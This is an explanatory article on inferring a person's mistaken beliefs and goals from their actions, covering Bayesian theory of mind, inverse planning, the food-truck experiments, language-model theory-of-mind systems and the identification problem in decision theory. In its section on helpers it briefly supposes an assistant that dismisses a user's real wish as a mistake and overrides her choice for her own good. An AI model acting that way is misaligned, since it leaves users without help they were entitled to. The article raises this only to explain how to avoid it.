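# Inferring a person's mistaken beliefs and true goals from what they do

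## Actions that make sense only given a mistaken belief

People explain what others do by what they believe and want. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind, and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of it since the 2000s. Baker's MIT thesis *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012) describes reasoning forwards from a person's mental states to predict behaviour, and backwards from behaviour to the mental states that would explain it. Reasoning backwards is difficult when the person is mistaken, because the observer has to infer the person's aims from behaviour that fails to achieve them. Anyone who helps other people faces this problem, as do the designers of robots and AI assistants.

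Suppose Ruth walks fifteen minutes to a bakery, not knowing that it closed for good last month. She finds the shutter down and walks home with nothing. A neighbour who knows about the closure sees her set out and come back.

The best explanation of Ruth's walk is that she wanted bread and thought the bakery was open. If so, her goal and reasoning were sound, and her plan failed because one of the facts behind it was out of date. If the neighbour ignores what Ruth believes, he or she might instead conclude that Ruth wanted the walk, since a walk is all she got, or that she wandered off more or less at random. Both explanations fit what the neighbour saw, but they are much less plausible.

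A belief here is how a person takes the world to be, and it can be more or less certain. Ruth might be certain that the bakery is open or only fairly sure. A false belief is one that does not match how the world is. Ruth's belief is false now, even though it was true until last month. A desire is how much a person values an outcome, so Ruth can desire bread a little or a lot. A goal is what a person is trying to bring about. Ruth's goal is to have bread in the house, and walking to the bakery is the action she chose to achieve it. A plan is a series of actions that a person expects, given her beliefs, to reach her goal.

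### Belief and desire act as a pair

The idea that belief and desire produce action only in combination is older than the models. In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach used it against logical behaviourism, the proposal to define each mental state by the outward behaviour that goes with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviourism uses the example of an umbrella. Neither wanting to stay dry nor believing it might rain will lead someone to carry an umbrella without the other. A behaviourist therefore has to mention a belief when defining the desire, and a desire when defining the belief. Donald Davidson later used the same pairing to explain what it is to act for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains his term "primary reason" as a belief together with a desire or some other favourable attitude.

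An observer can't infer either the belief or the goal from the action alone. A passer-by who sees the umbrella can infer that its owner wants to stay dry only by assuming that she expects rain, and can infer that she expects rain only by assuming that she minds getting wet.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), a conference paper that preceded the thesis of the same name, opens with a case much like Ruth's. Harold, a student, walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds it locked. The natural explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly thinks the library opens on Sundays. But he might be almost sure that it is closed and need the book so badly that even a slim chance is worth the walk. Baker and colleagues call the inference "ill-posed" because many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour, and a stronger desire can make up for a weaker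 belief. Choosing between them depends largely on the circumstances. The desperate explanation becomes more plausible if Harold turns up at midnight on a Saturday, and less plausible if he turns up at noon on a Tuesday. If he arrives after hours with a book that is due back tomorrow, he probably knows that the library is closed and is heading for the night drop box.

### Tools for working backwards

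Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed a general method for such cases, called inverse planning, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. The observer starts from a model of how a person with given beliefs and desires would plan, then works out which beliefs and desires would have led to the observed actions. The method relies on a principle of rationality, the expectation that people pursue what they want by reasonably efficient means.

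Expected utility makes that expectation precise. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by how probable the planner thinks it is. Suppose bread has a utility of 10 for Ruth and the effort of the walk has a utility of −2. If she is 95 per cent sure that the bakery is open, going is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, against 0 for staying at home, so she goes. If she knows that it has closed, going is worth −2, so she stays at home. The same calculation shows how desperate Harold would have to be. With only a 5 per cent chance of finding the door open, the walk is worthwhile only if he values what is inside at more than 40.

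People do not always take the best option, so most of the models use softmax choice, in which better actions are likelier but no action is certain. A parameter usually written β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, as in the neighbour's "more or less at random". As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. For a choice between two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are e^(β × d), where d is the gap between their expected utilities. If β is 2 and Ruth knows about the closure, she still sets out about 2 per cent of the time, through absent-mindedness or whatever else the model leaves out.

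*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule with costs in place of utilities, so the lower the cost of the plan an action begins, the more likely the action. The cost is that of reaching the goal from the state the person *believes* the world is in, whatever its actual state, so a false belief can change which actions are likely.

The observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer the explanation from the action. The prior is the probability the observer gives each explanation before the person acts. The likelihood is the probability that the person would act this way if the explanation were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each explanation given the action. Suppose the neighbour thinks that nine in ten people on the street have heard about the closure, and that a few of those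 enjoy the walk enough to make it worth 1 after subtracting the effort. With β = 2, the rounded percentages are as follows.

| What might be true of Ruth | Prior | Likelihood of setting out | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants bread and thinks the bakery is open | 10% | nearly 100% | 63% |
| Knows it has closed and enjoys the walk | 5% | 88% | 28% |
| Knows it has closed and does not enjoy the walk | 85% | 2% | 10% |

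The false belief starts with a probability of one in ten and ends as the leading explanation. An observer who assumes that everybody knows what the observer knows leaves this explanation out. The same calculation then gives a probability of 74 per cent to a love of walking and 26 per cent to a lapse. These are the neighbour's two misreadings, and the neighbour can reach them by reasoning correctly from a list that omits the false belief.

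The answer also depends heavily on the prior. If people on the street had been discussing the closure for a year, so that only one person in a hundred could have missed it, the pleasure walk would be the most likely explanation at 62 per cent, and the false belief would drop to 14 per cent. An observer can go wrong by overestimating how often people make mistakes as well as by forgetting that they make them.

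People seem to allow for false beliefs when judging others. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, asked participants what an animated figure wanted and believed as it walked between food trucks, and compared their answers with several models' output. A model that allowed for mistaken beliefs matched the participants' judgements of desire with a correlation of 0.91. When the model assumed that the figure always knew where every truck was, the correlation for desires fell to 0.72, and its output on beliefs was unrelated to the participants' answers. These correlations measure only agreement with human observers, whose accuracy can't be tested here because the animated figure had no real desires.

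Ruth's trip takes time, and she learns something on the way. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this kind of step-by-step choice by someone who cannot see the whole state of the world. It specifies the states the world might be in (bakery open, bakery closed), the actions available, how each action changes the situation, what the person can observe from where she stands, and what each outcome is worth to her. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The person acts on the probabilities she assigns to the possible states and revises them by Bayes' rule as she observes more. If she could see everything, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process, which cannot represent a person who is mistaken.

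Ruth cannot see the bakery's shutter from her front door, and she sets out 95 per cent confident that the bakery is open. When she turns the last corner, she sees that the shutter is down. Her confidence falls to almost nothing, and going home becomes the best plan. An observer who leaves out this change in belief will struggle to explain why she walked purposefully for fifteen minutes and then turned round.

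In a POMDP, gathering information also has a value. Ruth could have telephoned first. At 95 per cent confidence, a call would be worth making only if the trouble of calling counted for less than 0.1 on the same scale, because it would rarely save her a wasted trip. At 50 per cent, it would be worth up to 1. The fact that she didn't call is therefore slight evidence that she felt sure.

### Why a helper needs to know

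The neighbour has so far only watched. The stakes change when someone acts on Ruth's behalf, which makes Ruth that helper's principal. A user is a principal who is using an AI system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principal" in much the same way, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

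Suppose Ruth asks the assistant on her phone for the quickest way to a bakery that has closed down. If she thinks it is still open, she needs to be told that it has closed, and she will probably then change the plan herself. If she knows it has closed and wants, say, to photograph the old shopfront before the builders arrive, she needs directions. Her words are the same in both cases. This is why *UserHarness* (2026), a proposal for improving how AI agents reason about users, first reconstructs what the user has seen, what she may have missed and what she intends, and only then predicts what she will do.

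A helper does not always need to correct a false belief, either. In *MindHelper* (2026), a paper on robot assistants, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent as long as the error does him no harm. When the error keeps him from finding the apple, the robot takes it from the refrigerator and hands it to him. Most people hold many outdated beliefs at any moment, and a helper that pointed out each one would soon annoy them.

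A helper who misjudges the situation can fail in two opposite ways. One is literal compliance, which means carrying out a request that defeats its own purpose, as when the assistant gives Ruth the route and she walks to a closed bakery. *BASIS* (2026) gives a software example in which a user asks to reinstall a package that she wrongly thinks is missing, and reinstalling it doesn't clear her error message. The opposite failure is wrongly presumed error, which means dismissing a real wish as a mistake. In this case, the assistant assumes that nobody would want to visit a closed bakery and sends Ruth to a supermarket, so she doesn't get the photograph she wanted. If the helper goes further and overrides her choice for her own good, that is paternalism.

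AI developers now write guidance that addresses both failures. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. Askell and colleagues also distinguish a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, they say Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes a similar balance, in which models should go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions, while staying faithful to those intentions and to human oversight.

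Neither document can settle the matter with an instruction to always favour one explanation. On the neighbour's original figures, 63 of every hundred people who set out as Ruth did are mistaken about the bakery, and 28 want the walk. A helper who redirects them all to the supermarket fails the 28, but letting them all continue without comment fails the 63. Mentioning the closure and letting them choose would serve both groups, though it would tell some people what they already know.

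## How a Bayesian model infers beliefs and goals together

Ruth's neighbour used a single action to judge three ready-made explanations. A more general model has to generate the explanations itself, from an account of how people see, learn and plan, and keep revising them as the person moves. The standard example is the Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), a form of inverse planning that infers a person's beliefs and desires together. It is the model behind the food-truck experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2017.

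The main example is a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit his campus, one Korean (K), one Lebanese (L) and one Mexican (M), but the university has only two parking spots for them. As he leaves his office, he can see K in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past K and around the building, sees L parked there, turns back and goes to K. People who watch this conclude that he likes M best and L least, and that he expected to find M behind the building. The M truck never appears, so an observer who considered only where the student went could not identify it as his goal.

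### From the world to an action, and back again

The model first runs forwards, from the world to an action. The student can see in every direction but not through walls. He holds a probability for each thing that might be in the far spot (L, M or nothing), and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when the spot comes into view. He then plans, with a utility for each truck and a small negative utility for each step, and chooses his actions by softmax given his current beliefs. Together these parts make up a POMDP.

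In the 2011 version of their model, Baker and colleagues let a truck be worth anything from −20 to 100 and subtracted 1 for each step. They also gave the student a small chance of failing to notice something in plain view, so the student could still hold a false belief after looking at the evidence.

Neither version gives the student a separate wish to find things out. He goes round the building because what he learns there may lead to a better lunch. If the wall had a nearer window that he could look through but not climb through, the 2017 model would in some cases predict that he goes to the window first.

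The observer then works backwards. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the student's desires, P what he perceives and S the situation (where he is and where the trucks are). B stands for his beliefs before he looks (B₀) and after (B₁), and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of beliefs, desires, perceptions and situations, then rescales the results.

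The factors follow the order of events when read from right to left. Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior, which Baker and colleagues kept nearly flat for starting beliefs and utilities. Pr(P | S) is the probability that the student would see this from where he stands. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the probability that he would then hold belief B₁, so a student who was sure of M and sees L should end up sure of L. Pr(A | B₁, D), which comes from the planner, is the probability that someone with that belief and those desires would act this way.

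With a flat prior, belief and desire appear together only in the planning factor, which creates the trade-off between them. The equation also excludes wishful thinking, since wanting M doesn't affect what the student sees or concludes.

The observer multiplies in new factors at each step of the path. The student's belief after one step carries over to the next, while his desires stay fixed for the episode. His later actions can therefore change the observer's estimate of what he believed at the start.

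### The food-truck case in numbers

In a small version of the problem, suppose the student has one of three preference orders: M over K over L, L over K over M, or K above both others. He also starts out either sure that M is in the far spot or sure that L is. The observer gives each of the six combinations a probability of one in six. To keep the arithmetic simple, an action has a probability of 0.9 if it fits a combination and 0.1 if it doesn't. The percentages in the table are rounded.

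| Likes best | Expects in the far spot | Likelihood of walking past K | Likelihood of returning to K after seeing L | Posterior after walking past K | Posterior after returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, then K | M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 41% | 69% |
| M, then K | L | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 8% |
| L, then K | L | 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% | 8% |
| L, then K | M | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 1% |
| K | M | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 8% |
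| K | L | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 8% |

Walking past K makes sense only if the student expects to find his favourite round the corner. After that move, M and L each have a probability of about 0.45 of being his favourite, and K has a probability of 0.09. The observer has learned nothing yet about what he expects to find, so the probability that he expects M is still 0.5. Then he sees L and turns back, which strongly suggests that he prefers K to L. The probability that M is his favourite rises to about 0.76, and the probability that he had expected to find M rises to about 0.77.

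The second of those changes happens because his turning back is evidence of what he wants, and what he wants is evidence of which expectation would have sent him round the building. This holds even though his old expectation no longer affects what he does once he has seen L.

If the observer assumes that the student knew all along that L was there, only the three rows in which the student expects L remain. Each contains one action that fits and one that doesn't, so all three have the same weight (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), and each preference order has a probability of one third. The observer therefore learns nothing from the trip about what the student wants.

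### What people inferred from the same trips

In Experiment 1, 16 participants from an MIT subject pool watched short animations of such trips. They rated on seven-point scales how much the figure liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios, which differed in the trucks present, the layout of the buildings, the starting point and the path. They compared the average ratings with the output of BToM and three rival models. One rival assumed that the figure always knew where every truck was, and another assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked. The third predicted the ratings from features of the motion, such as movement towards a truck, without modelling a mind.

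| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Figure always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion features only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When Baker and colleagues averaged the scenarios within seven basic types, BToM's correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

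Leaving out false beliefs was certain to worsen the fit to the belief ratings. The worse fit to the desire ratings is more informative. It arises because, as the worked example shows, an observer who rules out mistaken beliefs can't explain why someone would walk towards a truck that isn't there. Ignoring the effort of walking has a similar effect, because a detour is evidence of a strong desire only if it takes effort.

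The model also matched people's judgments on finer points. When the far spot turned out to be empty, neither people's ratings nor the model's output distinguished a preference for M from one for L, since a student looking for either would have turned back. Some animations ended after the student paused for one frame on first seeing L. People took the pause as weak evidence that he had hoped for something else, and the model gave the same result.

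Although there were 73 scenarios, the desire result in effect rests on only seven types of situation. People's desire ratings hardly varied among scenarios of the same type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's output for individual scenarios had almost no relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Belief ratings did shift with small changes in the layout, and the model followed those shifts modestly (0.28).

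The model matched people's judgements of beliefs less closely than their judgements of desires, and the judgements of beliefs also varied more. In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues suggested that this was because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, a person who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in it.

In Experiment 2, Baker and colleagues asked 176 people recruited online to infer where three food carts stood from a figure's path, rather than what he believed or wanted. Participants couldn't see the carts, but they were told that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. In one case he sees the north spot, goes on to the west one, then returns to the north and stays. Participants overwhelmingly placed B in the north, A in the west and C in the east. That makes sense if A was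 closed, because a figure who had found C in the west would have gone east to look for A. BToM's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.63 for a model without false beliefs, 0.46 for one that ignored the effort of walking, and 0.61 for one based on motion features.

### How far the experiments go

The belief ratings alone don't show that people reason with anything like BToM, because the motion features did about as well as the full model on them in Experiment 1 (0.77 against 0.78). The features use little more than the rule that people walk towards what they think is there. Baker and colleagues point out that this rule's predictions bunch into two clusters, so it captures the direction of people's judgements but misses the gradations. It was also the worst of the four models on desires, and it needed 48 newly fitted weights to reach 0.61 in Experiment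 2. Better evidence for BToM is that one model with few adjustable parameters handled desires, beliefs and hidden carts, while the motion features had to be refitted for each.

Baker and colleagues built 78 scenarios but left out five in which the figure took a longer route to look at the far spot when a shorter one was open. No belief about the trucks or preference among them could make that sensible. The 2011 paper seems to report the same experiment, since the design and the numbers of participants match. That paper kept the five scenarios, which produced most of the largest outliers, and instead dropped the unfinished paths, because many participants had found those confusing. The correlations calculated without the five scenarios therefore cover only behaviour that some combination of belief and desire would justify. Real people also plan badly, and a helper has to deal with them when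 they do, which calls for different models.

BToM could match observers' judgements and still be wrong about the people they observe, because the observers may be wrong themselves. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people overestimate one another's rationality. If they do, an assistant designed to match human judgement would make the same error.

They use "joint" inference to mean only that conclusions about beliefs and conclusions about desires constrain each other. Their program evaluates every pairing of belief and desire at once, but they don't claim that people do. An observer might start with no view about the student's beliefs, infer his desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to work out what he must have believed.

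### Sentences about what someone believes

Rating scales are a narrow way to describe beliefs, which people also express in sentences, saying that someone "thinks the key might be in box 2" or "doesn't know that the shop has closed". In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of inference to predict how people judge such sentences. Their participants watched a player in a maze collect keys from boxes, unlock doors of the matching colour and head for one of four gems. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, people rate it very unlikely that he believes box 1 holds a blue key. The model's output correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements of the goal and at 0.92 with their ratings of the sentences. But the model assumed that the player knew what was in every box, so it did not account for false beliefs.

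In a second paper, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and gave the player uncertain and sometimes mistaken beliefs about the boxes. Their model, LaBToM, uses a small language model to translate each English sentence into a formal one, where words about belief become thresholds on the probability the player assigns to a statement. "Believes" requires a probability of at least 0.75, "must" 0.95 and "might" 0.20. "Knows" has the same threshold as "believes" and also requires that the belief be true. The model infers the player's goal and beliefs together and checks the formal sentence against the result.

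One of the sentences LaBToM scores is "The player thought that the blue key must be in box 3." The score rises as the player walks to box 3 and looks inside. The box is empty, but the score stays high because the sentence is about what he thought before he looked. LaBToM treats past and present beliefs separately, so it would have to score a sentence about his present belief again at that point.

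Some participants wrote the sentences, and others rated a selection of them. LaBToM's correlation with those ratings was 0.76. It fell to 0.10 when Ying and colleagues made the player's beliefs always true, and to 0.40 when they removed the player's ability to plan for keys. The best language model they tried was GPT-4o, which reached 0.52 when given pictures, a written account of the scene and sample ratings. It gave high scores to many sentences that people thought unlikely. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. Ying and colleagues also fitted the thresholds to the ratings, which favours LaBToM, but it still led when they deliberately chose unfavourable settings.

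Every sentence's LaBToM score starts at 0.5, however likely the sentence was beforehand, and changes only as the player's actions support it or count against it. The score is therefore not the probability that the sentence is true. Ying and colleagues chose this scoring because people seem to use the rating scale this way. A helper also needs the prior, because it can change which explanation is most probable, as it did for Ruth's walk.

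### Letting a language model build the agent model

For each maze, LaBToM works through every combination of goal, starting belief and layout. There can be nearly 6,000 combinations, and processing a single action can take 20 seconds. Someone also has to specify the maze, the possible goals and the possible beliefs in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this instead. Given an account of a scene and a question about it, AutoToM picks out the actions and events and proposes which mental variables matter. The language model suggests a few candidate values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that a hand-built model would calculate. AutoToM then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds a variable, such as a goal or a belief, or includes an earlier step of the story.

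In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM estimates the probability that she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model leaves out her goal and her action, and gives 0.50. Adding both raises the probability to 0.97, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were spoiled.

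Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM, with GPT-4o as its underlying language model, on two benchmarks and reported results for belief and goal questions separately. On MMToM-QA, which covers people searching for things at home, AutoToM answered 89 per cent of the belief questions and 62 per cent of the goal questions correctly. GPT-4o alone scored 56 and 32 per cent. On MuMA-ToM, which involves several people, AutoToM scored 88 per cent on beliefs and 77 per cent on goals.

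That seems to contradict the finding that beliefs are harder to infer than desires. A sample question from MMToM-QA suggests an explanation. Mark has looked in the stove and several cupboards and is about to open the microwave. If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think that it is in the microwave? His belief is easy to infer because the question includes his goal, whereas the observer of the food trucks had to infer both. AutoToM also did worse when it had to reason backwards from a person's action to her belief. It scored 79 per cent on false-belief questions of this kind in a third benchmark, BigToM, and 94 per cent on those that required reasoning forwards from what the person had seen.

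AutoToM's rule for when to stop looking for a better model is questionable, because a model can give a confident answer as a result of leaving something out. The rule scores each model by the certainty of its answer, minus a small penalty for each mental variable, and accepts the model once its score reaches that of a coin toss. With two possible answers and three variables, AutoToM stops when one answer reaches about 67 per cent. The neighbour who forgot that Ruth might be mistaken was 74 per cent sure that she loved the walk, so he would have stopped there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable. On the household questions, using a POMDP every time scored 80 per cent overall, compared with 76 per cent for the models AutoToM chose. Across all five benchmarks, however, AutoToM's chosen models scored 81 per cent, compared with 72 per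 cent for the POMDP.

A related planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each successive action would be under each pairing of goal and belief, then selects the pairing with the highest total. This is enough to answer a test question, but a helper who kept only the top explanation of Ruth's walk would overlook the 28 per cent who want the exercise.

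### Recovering minds that the experimenters had set

Each question in these benchmarks has a short list of possible answers, one of which is right. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, using simulated pedestrians whose desires and beliefs the researchers chose. Each pedestrian has preferences among 24 places, including places to eat or study, and may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. On each trip, he picks a kind of activity, chooses a suitable place that he believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route there. A neural network receives ten of his other trips, five recent trips, and part of the current one. It estimates his desires and beliefs, then predicts his destination from those estimates and the path so far. During training, the network also received the true desires and beliefs,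 which are not available for real people.

The network picked the right destination out of 24 in 36 per cent of cases when half of the path was visible, and in 56 per cent when all of it was. During training, the mismatch between its estimates of desires and the true desires fell from 0.69 to 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match.

The network did much worse on false beliefs. It was right 76 per cent of the time about whether the pedestrian believed a place was open, but answering "open" every time would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. The more useful measure is F1 for the places he believed were closed. It combines the share of those places that the network identified with the share of its "closed" answers that were right. The network scored 0.39 out of a possible 1.

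Doering and colleagues then made false beliefs more common, with up to half of the places believed closed, and F1 rose to 0.52. They conclude that the earlier score was low largely because there were too few examples. But part of the rise is automatic, because F1 tends to be higher when the thing being detected is more common. Answering "closed" every time would score about 0.24 in the first setting and 0.46 in the second, so the network's lead over that rule shrank. The network's lead over chance stayed about the same on another standard measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

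The network barely used its belief estimates either. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief component and retrained the system, its accuracy at predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. They also tried keeping the component and editing it so that the pedestrian "believed" his destination was closed, but the predicted probability that he was heading there fell by only about two points.

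In Experiment 1, by contrast, leaving out false beliefs made the inferences about desire much worse. The most likely explanation is that the two studies involve different mistakes. Every place in the simulation is open, so the only possible mistake is to think that an open place is closed. A pedestrian who makes that mistake goes somewhere else and gets what he went there for, so his destination is always his goal, and the only sign of his mistake is the visit he doesn't make. The student expected a truck that wasn't there, and Ruth expected a closed bakery to be open, so neither found what they wanted at the place they reached.

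## Why choices alone cannot separate a belief from a goal

Ann is 90 per cent sure that a shop is open and values the visit at 10. Ben is only 30 per cent sure, but he values the visit at 30. Both expect a value of 9 from going, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.3 × 30. If the effort of walking there is worth −8 to each of them, going is worth 1 more than staying at home, and softmax choice with β = 2 gives each an 88 per cent chance of setting out. An observer who sees only whether someone sets out can't tell whether that person thinks like Ann or like Ben. Each choice is equally likely under either explanation, so Bayes' rule leaves the observer's starting probabilities unchanged, even after a year of watching.

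The observer could offer a bet that pays 5 if the shop is open and costs 20 if it is shut. Ann expects to gain 2.5 from it (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20) and Ben expects to lose 12.5, so she should accept and he should refuse. But this test works only if money matters as much to Ben when the shop is shut as when it is open. Without that assumption, Ben could have preferences that lead him to choose as Ann does, on this bet and in every other choice.

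### Changing the belief and the desire together

Let s stand for a state the world might be in, p(s) for the probability Ann gives it, and u(a, s) for the utility to her of doing a in that state. To construct the matching Ben, replace p with his probabilities q and multiply every utility in state s by p(s)/q(s). The expected utility of a is then

Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(a, s) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

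The q's cancel, so every action keeps its expected utility, and softmax predicts the same choices at any β. This only requires q to be above zero wherever p is, because a state Ben considers impossible adds nothing to his expected utility, whatever the multiplier. Here the multiplier is 0.9/0.3 = 3 if the shop is open and 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 if it is shut.

| | Ann | The matching Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the shop is open | 0.9 | 0.3 |
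| Utility of going if it is open | 2 | 6 |
| Utility of going if it is shut | −8 | −1.14 |
| Utility of the bet if it is open | 5 | 15 |
| Utility of the bet if it is shut | −20 | −2.86 |
| Expected utility of going | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the bet | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Economists call this the identification problem, and more data on choices would not solve it. Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that even an observer who knew how someone would choose between any two acts, with any consequences in any state, could not tell what that person actually believed.

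Leonard Savage gave the classical solution in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He assumed that an outcome's value does not depend on the state in which the person receives it. This assumption rules out the matching Ben, so anyone who accepts the bet must be at least 80 per cent sure that the shop is open. The food-truck model similarly assumed that a truck was worth the same to the student in either parking spot, and that each step reduced his utility by the same amount whatever was behind the building.

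This seems reasonable for a short walk, but in other cases the value of an outcome plainly depends on the state. Tsakas adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Guillain-Barré syndrome has left a man paralysed, and he may or may not recover within the year. His wife, who is risk-neutral, is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If she would value it three times as much in that case, her indifference implies that she thinks his chance of recovering is 75 per cent.

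The wife's choices obey Savage's axioms whichever figure is right, so checking the axioms would not settle the matter. The axioms guarantee that some belief paired with state-independent utilities fits her choices, but that belief need not be hers. Her choices could refute the assumption that her utilities are state-independent, for instance if she sought risk only in the event of his recovery, but they could never confirm it. Savage, as quoted by Tsakas, admitted to Aumann that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better turned up.

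One response is that nothing is missing, because "belief" is only the name of a parameter in a model of choice. That view is harmless for predicting which policies the wife will buy, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether she has understood the prognosis. *Realism and representations in decision theory* also rejects it, treating some representations of a person as psychologically different even though they determine the same preferences.

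### Ramsey's coin and the charitable interpreter

Frank Ramsey had already found a simpler starting point in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. His method begins with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose Ruth prefers a loaf to a bun, but does not mind whether she gets the loaf on heads and the bun on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely.

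The observer can now use the coin to measure what she values. If she finds a guaranteed bun as good as a coin toss between a loaf and nothing, the bun is worth 5 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the loaf is 10. More comparisons like this fill in the rest of the scale. To measure how confident she is that the bakery is open, the observer looks for a guaranteed prize that she finds as good as "a loaf if the bakery is open, nothing if it is closed". If that prize is worth 9, she is 90 per cent sure the bakery is open.

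The last step fails if a loaf is worth more to Ruth when the bakery is open than when it is closed. Ramsey avoided this problem by treating each prize as a complete description of a possible world, so that a loaf with the bakery open and a loaf with it closed can have different values. But to determine those values, Ruth has to consider gambles in which a coin toss decides whether the bakery is open. She can tell the observer which of these gambles she would prefer, but nobody can offer her one, so a neighbour at the window will never see her take one.

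Donald Davidson and David Lewis addressed this problem by limiting which explanations an interpreter may consider. In essays both titled "Radical Interpretation" (1973 and 1974), they asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs and the meaning of the stranger's words, starting from almost nothing. Both held that the interpreter must assume the person is mostly rational and mostly right, because otherwise any behaviour can be explained by strange enough beliefs and desires to match.

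Davidson and Lewis understood "right" somewhat differently. Davidson stressed agreement between the person and the interpreter, but allowed for errors that the interpreter can explain. Lewis asked what the person ought to believe and want, given the life she has led and the evidence she has had. An interpreter who simply credited Ruth with as many true beliefs as possible would decide that she knew about the closure and liked the walk. By Lewis's standard, the better interpretation is that she was mistaken, because a customer who has heard nothing about a closure has good reason to think her bakery is still there.

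This principle of charity works like a prior, and it misleads the observer about anyone with unusual desires. If someone really values a visit at 30, a charitable observer will think instead that they are fairly sure the shop is open. The principle also assumes that people plan competently. If the observer has to infer how they plan as well, even more explanations fit the same choices.

### The same problem in economics and machine learning

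Two other fields study this problem in sequences of choices. Structural econometrics uses dynamic discrete choice models to infer what people want from decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which gives the utility of each action in each state, usually so that a machine can pursue the observed person's goals. The standard econometric model attributes variation in behaviour to passing influences that only the person can see, while the standard model in inverse reinforcement learning gives the person a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models lead to identical softmax choice probabilities, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them.

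In these models a person has a reward function, beliefs about how each action changes the state, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that choices cannot determine all three, because there are more unknowns than observations. With ten states and two actions, for example, the observer would have to recover 20 rewards and 180 independent transition probabilities from a complete record of choice probabilities, which contains ten independent numbers.

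The usual fix is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective beliefs equal the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those beliefs from what happened. In Ruth's case, this would rule out a false belief from the start. Rawat and Rust call the assumption strong and sometimes dubious, and add that "model-free" methods, which learn directly from recorded changes of state, rely on it implicitly.

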